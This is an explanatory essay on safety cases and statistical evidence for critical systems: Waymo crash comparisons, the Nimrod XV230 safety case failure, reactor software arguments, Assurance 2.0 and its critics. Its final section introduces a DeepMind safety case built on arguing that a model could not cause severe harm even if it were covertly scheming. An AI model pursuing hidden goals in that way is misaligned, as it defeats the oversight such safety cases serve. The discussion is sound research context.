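**Similar roads.** Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the places where its own cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the human benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles then than human drivers do, and too high if they drive a smaller share. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads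 that Waymo has mapped. The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on rural roads or in Minnesota winters.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says there is too little mileage data to make a separate benchmark for sober drivers. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles partly addresses the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with newer ones. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than vehicles overall.

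**Comparable crash reporting.** Waymo has to report even minor contact to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while the human figures come from police reports, which miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes because people never report them. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human total would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% after the correction.

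The count of three serious crashes is more fragile. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it as "unknown" if the report is not available in time. If six more crashes belonged in this category, the reduction would be 84%. Reporting rules can also change, as they did in June 2025, when a new version of NHTSA's reporting order took effect (Waymo, 2025).

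**Updates that do not make the car worse.** Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, so the total could hide a recent decline in safety. Earlier figures allow a rough check. Understanding AI reported 34 airbag crashes in the 96 million miles to June 2025, compared with 159 expected. Subtracting those from the current totals leaves 46 crashes in the next 175 million miles, compared with 278 expected. The reduction rose from 79% to about 83%, although changes in Waymo's method may explain some of the difference. The updates over that year do not seem to have made the fleet as a whole less safe, but these figures cannot show whether the next update will.

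Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so the mileage record covers the cars together with that support. That record would be weaker evidence of safety for a much larger fleet with fewer staff per car.

People may learn that a robotaxi always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The totals so far show no sign of this. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles, as Waymo summarises it, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The figures for 271.3 million miles are 93% and 86%. But robotaxis are still a small share of the cars in these cities, and drivers may adapt once they become common.

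Waymo publishes its method and crash data and discusses most of these limitations. The assumptions behind the tail estimate are about as explicit here as those behind the RSS proof. Outsiders can also alter an assumption in the estimate, such as the reporting correction, and see how much the result changes.

### Putting the assumptions into the calculation

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to express some of these assumptions as numbers. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have grounds for so much detail, so this method requires only one or two beliefs that they can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit these beliefs.

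Suppose the engineers have evidence from design, simulation and proof that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and let x be their doubt about this. In the worst case, if they are wrong, the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the number of fatality-free miles is then approximately

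n = ln(19x / (1 − x)) / (p − g)

Here p is the human fatality rate per mile, g is the target rate, one hundredth of p, and 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

| Doubt before road testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. At 50% doubt, the required distance almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At 5% doubt, the engineers already have the confidence they want, so the road test adds nothing to the argument.

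The method lets a proof count in the statistics, because a good proof of the car's safety functions can lower x. Reducing x from 90% to 10% cuts the required mileage by about 400 million miles. But an x of 10% means being 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people, which is a very strong belief before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating x from how often similar verified systems later turned out to have faults. That again requires a record of many comparable systems, which hardly exists for self-driving cars.

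The saving in miles also disappears once there are fatalities. To show a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers' after 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles, even with only 10% initial doubt, while the conventional method needs about 5 billion.

A second calculation considers a car that has driven the required 69 million miles and then receives a software update. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, all the old miles still count. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did, because the engineers' 90% confidence applied only to the original. The same figures apply to a move to another city.

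So the rule that any code change invalidates the earlier mileage record is too strict, but even small doubts about a new version can require many more miles of driving. According to Quartz, Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it was covering roughly 4 million a week that spring. At that pace, driving 19 million miles takes about five weeks, during which the new version is already carrying passengers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes conservative Bayesian inference in its templates, also concludes that each software version needs some road testing.

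Zhao and colleagues still assume that a failure is equally likely on every mile and that failures on different miles are independent, though they acknowledge this may not be true. Their method does not account for crashes missing from the data.

### What decides whether a new version is released

Waymo says it decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, based on its safety case and the tests behind it rather than its mileage record. The safety case's top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, it divides possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria for each, and presents evidence that the system meets them.

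Some of the evidence comes from models. Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These test results depend on simulated people behaving like real ones, and they don't provide the kind of guarantee that RSS offers.

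Waymo then uses the mileage record to check whether its approval process works. If an approved version has few crashes, Waymo has more reason to trust the process next time.

Regulators also see crash data after the cars are in service, because NHTSA's order requires crash reports. The agency can investigate and demand corrections. Developers have presented road-test results to Congress. Kalra and Paddock warned that safety might be impossible to establish before release. They suggested pilot studies and called for rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

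When the mileage record is used to check the approval process, each release counts as one trial, however many miles it drives. If a company had made 30 releases and none was worse than the one before, the 3/n bound would still allow a 10% chance that the next one will be worse. Reaching the 99% confidence in Zhao and colleagues' example would take about 300 such releases, and the company would have to be able to notice any that was worse.

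## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the danger

Waymo relies on a safety case when it decides whether to release new software. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had one for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, but it missed a fatal danger. On 2 September 2006, the year after the safety case was completed, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

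Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the UK government inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

### A hot pipe beside the fuel

A duct on the Nimrod carried hot air from one engine to another, so the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. Its pipes could reach 400 degrees. According to JPT's *Risk management*, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect.

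The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. XV230 had refuelled in the air minutes before it exploded. Haddon-Cave considers an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel, and he is certain that the duct ignited it. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

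### What happened to Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The list of hazards included the risk of a fire caused by the duct, as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems never properly assessed it and marked it "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately concealed from its customer how much work was unfinished.

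George Baber, who led the MOD team, later gave evidence to the inquest. A news report copied into a pilots' forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, quotes him saying that a meeting in August 2004 graded an explosion in the bay "improbable". According to Army Technology, he admitted that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action. After the meeting, the MOD team classed H73 as "Tolerable".

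Three months after the August meeting, the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, but the team did not reconsider.

The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression, as Haddon-Cave (2017) pointed out in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Without suppression, a fire in the bay was likely to destroy the aircraft, so q in the assumption-doubt formula was close to 1. He also found a more general fault in military safety cases for old aircraft, which described each aircraft as designed and ignored its deterioration since then.

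In the terms used for the robot arm, someone had written the hazard down and engineers could have checked it by examining the bay, but nobody checked it properly or recorded why it was treated lightly.

### Thirty years without this accident

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption was an estimate of the probability of a rare catastrophe, although nobody calculated it.

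If the engineers had done the calculation from 30 years without a loss of this kind, the 3/n bound would still have allowed a rate as high as one such loss every ten years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t / (t + s), gives about a 3% chance of a loss somewhere in the fleet in the following year, which is a high risk for an accident likely to kill everyone on board. To justify a lower estimate, the engineers would have needed evidence about the condition of the duct and the fuel couplings, which a proper assessment of H73 should have provided.

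Even the 3% is too favourable, because air-to-air refuelling had been a permanent feature only since about 1989. For fires caused by refuelling, the relevant record in 2004 was therefore about 15 years long, and the same formula gives about 6%. The longer record also depended on several hidden assumptions.

| Hidden assumption | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The aircraft had not changed | British Aerospace had modified it twice, and it was ageing |
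| The RAF was using it as before | Operations had increased since the late 1990s, including in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq |
| Maintenance was as good as before | The Nimrod force had fewer staff and less experience |
| A flight that landed safely showed no sign of danger | Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks |

An airworthiness team had already questioned these assumptions in a 1998 report, which the review describes in its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and that shrinking resources conflicted with the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". At that time, the RAF planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but delays to its replacement kept the old aircraft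 in service longer.

### Why the reviewers did not catch it

The MOD team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, did not help prepare the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

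Two organisations were supposed to check BAE Systems' work, but both trusted it and shared the company's assumption that the aircraft was safe. The three organisations' mistakes were therefore no more independent than those of Knight and Leveson's programmers.

The MOD was also under severe pressure to save money. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and Baber told the inquiry that he had at times lacked supervision. Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the failures of the MOD team's leaders but do not excuse them.

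Audits offered little protection because auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the conclusions were right. Witnesses had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001. One former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

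### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. She advised the US presidential commission after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when many people were recommending safety cases for offshore drilling. She studied the idea and argued against it in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers that took its title from a newspaper article.

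Her main objection is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to overlook evidence against it. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and a regulator who reads the finished argument may adopt the same way of thinking. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

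Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might choose. She once asked a European regulator how he could tell whether a company's probability calculations were reasonable if he did not understand the design behind them, and he had no answer. Reviewing these arguments also takes many people. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

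Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator draws on past accidents to decide what every company must do. Civil aviation works this way, and so does SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. She argues that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose which evidence to present.

A simple design rule might well have helped the Nimrod. Baber called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. An inspector could have enforced a rule against this without estimating how likely a fire was.

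But rules depend on assumptions too. Tracy White, another engineer in the *NYTimes* discussion, objected that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they completed the required steps, without explaining why those steps are enough for that system. The assumption that the steps are enough remains hidden. People who write a safety case must at least defend that assumption.

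Compulsory steps don't remove judgement either, because someone has to decide whether a company has carried them out properly. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Their success could mean that fixed rules protect them, as Leveson believes, or that competent reviewers can resist the bias under either system.

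The Nimrod case only partly supports her objection. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is the kind of starting point she warns about. But QinetiQ didn't interpret the reports in a biased way, because it hadn't read them. Those involved treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise, and people can treat a prescribed procedure the same way.

### From safety cases to risk cases

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identified resemble those in Haddon-Cave's review. The review still recommended that the MOD keep safety cases, and Haddon-Cave later called them "invaluable" when used properly. The review made 90 recommendations in total, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

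Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise risk case, which the MOD would write itself and keep up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. He also endorsed a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that the argument should be "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe".

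A new name would do little by itself, but the other changes deal with specific failures. A short document is easier to read in full, and a mechanic from Kinloss would have known about leaks and ageing pipes that were not in the original design. Assurance 2.0, a later method, includes challenging the argument as part of the work.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety case regime for offshore oil, gives another answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why Britain and Australia rely on a strong regulator to challenge each offshore safety case. He considers the Nimrod a seriously flawed example and thinks Leveson gave it too much weight. His answer depends on having enough expert inspectors, so it doesn't address her concern about countries that have few.

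The written safety case also helped investigators. One reason MOD guidance gives for keeping written records is that they preserve knowledge when staff leave. The Nimrod records let Haddon-Cave establish that BAE Systems had left H73 open, that the MOD team had then called it tolerable and that QinetiQ had approved the work. He would have had much less to examine if everyone had relied only on the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The MOD could also have seen the danger in these records before the loss of XV230 if someone had read them critically.

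### The evidence that safety cases work

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, describe the evidence as poor, although they work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. The main study they found, from 2017, relied on earlier publications and interviews. They consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

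An older review, completed by the consultancy Vectra in 2003, is more favourable. Wilkinson quotes it as finding "good support" for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Staff at some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies questioned the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it mainly shows what people in the industry thought.

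Accident records are harder to interpret. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea have stopped since safety cases were introduced. If such accidents had happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 14% chance of none in 20 years and a 5% chance of none in 30, even if nothing had changed. A long enough gap is some evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from safety cases, better technology or a stronger regulator.

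Leveson's comparisons have the same weakness. She points out that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules. But Wilkinson notes that US nuclear submarines belong to a few similar classes under one organisation, while oil companies run many different kinds of installation, so rules that suit submarines may not suit oil installations. He also found no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases.

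Researchers can't easily make up for the rarity of disasters by counting minor accidents instead. Wilkinson says that ordinary workplace injuries do not correlate with the failures that destroy an oil platform, so a drop in injuries is little evidence that those failures have become less likely.

A controlled trial would require two teams to develop the same system, one with a safety case and one without. Habli and colleagues doubt that any company would pay for this. Because money spent on one safety method can't be spent on another, they think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which settings. They propose observing engineers at work to learn how a safety case changes what they do, then testing rival explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases.

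## Reactor protection software: combining proof with testing

The organisations that checked the Nimrod's safety case all believed the aircraft was safe. Supporting a safety claim with two argument legs that depend on different assumptions can guard against such a shared mistake. The British nuclear industry did this for Sizewell B, a power station whose primary protection system uses software to shut down the reactor in an emergency.

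Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, write that the difficulty at Sizewell B was deciding what anyone could claim about the software's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when the reactor needs it. The safety case used a two-legged argument, following a "special case" procedure in Britain's safety principles for nuclear plants. Citing the regulators' account of Sizewell B, they describe an arrangement in which one leg uses indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process. The other directly examines the finished software through operational testing and *static analysis*, which examines a program's code without running it.

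In that arrangement, static analysis and testing belong to the same leg. Def Stan 00-55, a British military software standard, separates them, putting a logical proof in one leg and statistical testing in the other.

A second leg can make up for false assumptions or insufficient evidence in the first. For example, tests against the original requirements might reveal that the specification behind a proof is wrong. If nobody can run enough tests, static analysis can add support.

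### What a second leg adds

More failure-free tests cannot reduce the doubt about whether the tests match real use, so suppose the engineers add a proof instead. Let the probability of a false assumption be 1% for the proof and 5% for the test record. If the two are independent, the probability that both rest on false assumptions is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%.

But both legs could depend on the same wrong requirement. The engineers might have set the shutdown temperature too high, in which case the proof would show that the program obeys the setting, and the testers would mark its behaviour as correct. An additional 0.5% chance of such an error would raise the probability that both legs are wrong to about 0.55%, eleven times what it would otherwise be. Halving the 5% doubt about the tests would lower this only to about 0.53%, so the engineers would do better to check the requirement. Independence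 between the legs is an assumption, and a safety case that relies on it should state and justify it.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much the second leg is worth. Let a be the doubt that remains after testing even if the testing assumptions hold, b the assumption doubt for the proof, and r the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. Then

total doubt ≤ a(b − r) + r

If only the proof's assumptions are false, the test record still supports the claim, with doubt a. If both sets of assumptions are false, the formula treats the claim as false.

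In their example, a is 10% and the doubt about each leg's assumptions is also 10%. Testing alone then gives 81% confidence, and proof alone gives 90%. The table compares a proof paired with a test record to two separate test records.

| Probability that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence from two test records | Confidence from proof and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent doubts) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
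| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

The 94.5% and the 90% in the last column follow from the formula, and the other figures come from Bloomfield and Littlewood. If the assumptions always fail together, adding a test record to a proof gives no more confidence than the proof alone.

They think independence is unlikely. An engineer who learned that the tests did not match real use would have reason to wonder what else the team had misunderstood, including when it wrote the specification. They also mention a historical study showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their values for constants such as the speed of light, even though they check each other's work in many laboratories.

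Engineers could try to design the legs so that each covers the other's weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood see some hope in this, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of programs. But engineers would probably have to assume less in each leg, and they would then usually need more evidence.

The results of one leg can also affect the other. A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults. The tests could still provide statistical support for the claim that the failure probability is below 0.001, since one failure and 6,635 successes give 99% confidence in it. In practice, the British nuclear industry would not accept software that failed a test, regardless of the statistics.

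### A model of the specification and the test oracle

That last point comes from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), which studies a proof leg and a testing leg in more detail. In its example, an imaginary expert wants to know whether a protection system's failure probability is below 0.001. The proof leg depends on the specification, and the testing leg depends on the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each test result is correct.

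Littlewood and Wright connect these in a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts directly influence others.

- The correctness of the specification influences the oracle's correctness, the system's true failure probability and the outcome of the verification.
- The true failure probability influences the verification and the test results.
- The oracle's correctness influences the test results.

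The specification therefore affects both legs. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that every program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. They also assume that the tests match real use perfectly, which they describe as unrealistic. They then ask how much doubt remains if the verification succeeds and 4,602 tests produce no failures.

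In the simplest example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times higher, if the oracle is certain to be wrong then.

In a less extreme example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 4%. The doubt is 12% after verification alone, 7.4% after testing alone and 6.2% after both, so adding verification to testing removes only about a sixth of the remaining doubt.

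In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging result, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together reduce it to 4.5%. However, this depends on believing that the oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, but only 38% if the specification is right, which is hard to believe when people usually derive the oracle from the specification. These figures follow from the printed probabilities, which give a covariance of −0.075 between correctness of the specification and of the oracle, although the text beside them gives +0.075. The last two rows of the table apply Littlewood and Wright's formula to other covariances, with everything else unchanged.

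| Covariance | Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after both legs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.075, as printed | 10% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 17.5% | 6.9% |
| +0.075 | 25% | 9.1% |

With a positive covariance, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results make the expert less confident. In one, the expert starts with 99.6% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. After 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence falls to 66.8%.

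The reason is that the tests showed fewer failures than the expert would expect. If the specification is right, the expert expects a failure probability of about 0.0004, which would produce about seven failures in that many tests. With a working oracle, the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. The expert also initially gave a 0.4% probability that both the specification and the oracle were wrong. In that case the system would probably be very unreliable, but the tests would be certain to show no failures. The clean record therefore raises the probability that both are wrong from 0.4% to 33%.

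A proof can have the same effect when engineers add it to a test record, as in another of their examples.

| Evidence | Confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Here the expert is almost certain the specification is correct, but gives the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect. An imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, while any program would pass against a wrong one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, so tests that report no failures are little evidence that the program is correct.

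The pessimistic assumptions in these examples may exaggerate the effect. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs are implausible, and they do not claim that real experts reason this way. They also found no case in which failure-free tests lowered confidence after verification had raised it.

Engineers still have a reason to reread the specification when a proof succeeds more easily than expected, as happened with the AI-written programs that Vempaty and colleagues studied.

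### Two channels instead of two legs

A two-legged argument offers two sets of evidence about one system. A *two-channel system* has two devices, either of which can shut the reactor down, so it fails only if both fail. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply the channels' failure probabilities.

Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, identified a different pair of numbers that can be multiplied. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain the result. Channel A is complicated and will fail occasionally. Channel B performs only the essential functions and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Then

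system's failure probability ≤ A's failure probability × probability that B is imperfect

The system fails only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. If we cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, the system fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect are known, a failure of A on a particular demand therefore gives no information about whether B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. The failure probabilities of the two channels cannot be multiplied in this way, because an unusually difficult demand can make both channels fail.

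If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for A, and analysis of a small program might support the figure for B.

In practice, an expert has to estimate both numbers, and the estimates may depend on each other. Suppose the expert thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. The numbers are 0.0002 and 0.002 if the developers were careful, and 0.0018 and 0.018 if they were careless. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

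A shared mistake matters much more. If there is a 0.0001 probability that a wrong requirement makes both channels fail on a given demand, the total probability that both fail is about 0.00011, and more than 90% of it comes from the shared mistake. Making channel A ten times more reliable would then reduce the total by only about 8%.

Burns and Littlewood apply the method to systems that must respond before a deadline. Engineers measure how long channel A takes, and use static analysis to calculate the longest time channel B could take. Burns and Littlewood argue that the expert's two estimates can also be independent here. However, they assume that the deadlines are short enough for safe operation. If a deadline were too long, both channels could meet it and still respond too late. They state this assumption but leave it to the people who set the requirements, so their bound does not include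 it.

### How testing and static analysis remove different doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, proposes a stricter way to write safety cases. It restricts arguments to a few types of building block. A step can include a *sideclaim*, which states the conditions under which the step is valid, so reviewers know where to find assumptions. Reviewers check the logic and evidence and look for defeaters. They calculate how confident they are only after resolving any problems.

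*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Such code should never run in normal operation, but a fault might activate it, with unpredictable results. Thorough test coverage of the program's structure can support the claim, but only if engineers measured coverage on the program the computer actually runs, not on the source code. Static analysis also supports the claim.

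Bloomfield and Rushby define a *concern* as a specific scenario in which the claim is false. Testing and static analysis each rule out some concerns, with some overlap. Confidence in the claim is therefore the confidence from testing plus the confidence from static analysis, minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice.

Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, static analysis rules out 90% of the concerns that testing leaves. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. If static analysis rules out only concerns that testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at 95%.

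The sideclaim is that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by their confidence in the sideclaim, here 90%, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but for a different reason than the drops Littlewood and Wright found. Multiplying counts confidence as zero if the sideclaim is false, even though the testing result would still stand. If confidence is 95% in that case, the overall figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

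The choice of formula for combining confidences can matter more than the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% and combine them in several ways.

| Assumed relation between the three subclaims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they are related | at least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
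| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the claim | 85% |
| Each rules out concerns about the whole claim, with complete overlap | 90% |
| Each rules out concerns about the whole claim, independently | 99.7% |

A reader who sees only "99.7%" cannot tell that it relies on an assumption of independence. For more complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a belief network like Littlewood and Wright's. In one example, with numbers they describe as "plucked from the air", an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the oracle is poor. If engineers first require good evidence that the specification is testable, the chance falls to 13%. The exact figures mean little, but the exercise shows that engineers should examine the oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct.

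### NASA's objection to confidence scores

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. For each method, they looked for a case in which it gave an implausible result, and they found one for nine of the 12. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit the purpose.

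One common fault was that a high average could hide a serious gap. Suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards, with 95% confidence that each of 19 is under control and 5% confidence about the last. The average is 90.5%, although the system is probably unsafe. The score can also depend on how people divide the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

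When Graydon and Holloway tested another method by lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Such a score would hardly reveal a hidden assumption that the list is complete.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. Most papers offered only an example with a plausible answer. Researchers tested one method in an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgements differed from the calculated ones by roughly one category on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to tune the method. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone uses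 them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because reviewers calculate a score only after judging the argument sound. They would reject an argument with 5% confidence in one hazard, or 0.01% in the hazard list, before averaging. They consider the example with ten subclaims contrived, since people would normally have less confidence in each small piece of evidence than in the whole.

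The reply deals with the particular examples, but it relies on reviewers to notice the weak subclaim. On the Nimrod, the MOD team classed the fatal hazard as tolerable, so the hazard would have passed such a check if the reviewers had accepted that judgement. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that a figure of 99% is right 99% of the time. Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies, while Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples.

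Words can also mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that NASA's managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather. They recommend confidence scores mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth its cost. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, notes their earlier warning that the scores' absolute values have little significance.

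However, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the score to calculate total risk with a formula of the same form as the assumption-doubt formula, where the score's absolute value matters a great deal. With 99.5% confidence in the argument and q = 1, the risk could be as high as 0.5% per demand, five times the 0.001 in Littlewood and Wright's example. If the true confidence were 95%, the risk could be as high as 5% per demand.

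## Google DeepMind's safety case for its models and the outside review

Robin Bloomfield has also helped apply Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case for an AI model. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote the case in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. The case makes an *inability argument*, an argument that a system lacks the abilities needed to cause a certain harm.

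This harm would come from a *misaligned* model, which has goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call a model *scheming* if it pursues such goals covertly. Proving that a model has no such goals is very hard, so Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them.

### The chain from ability to harm

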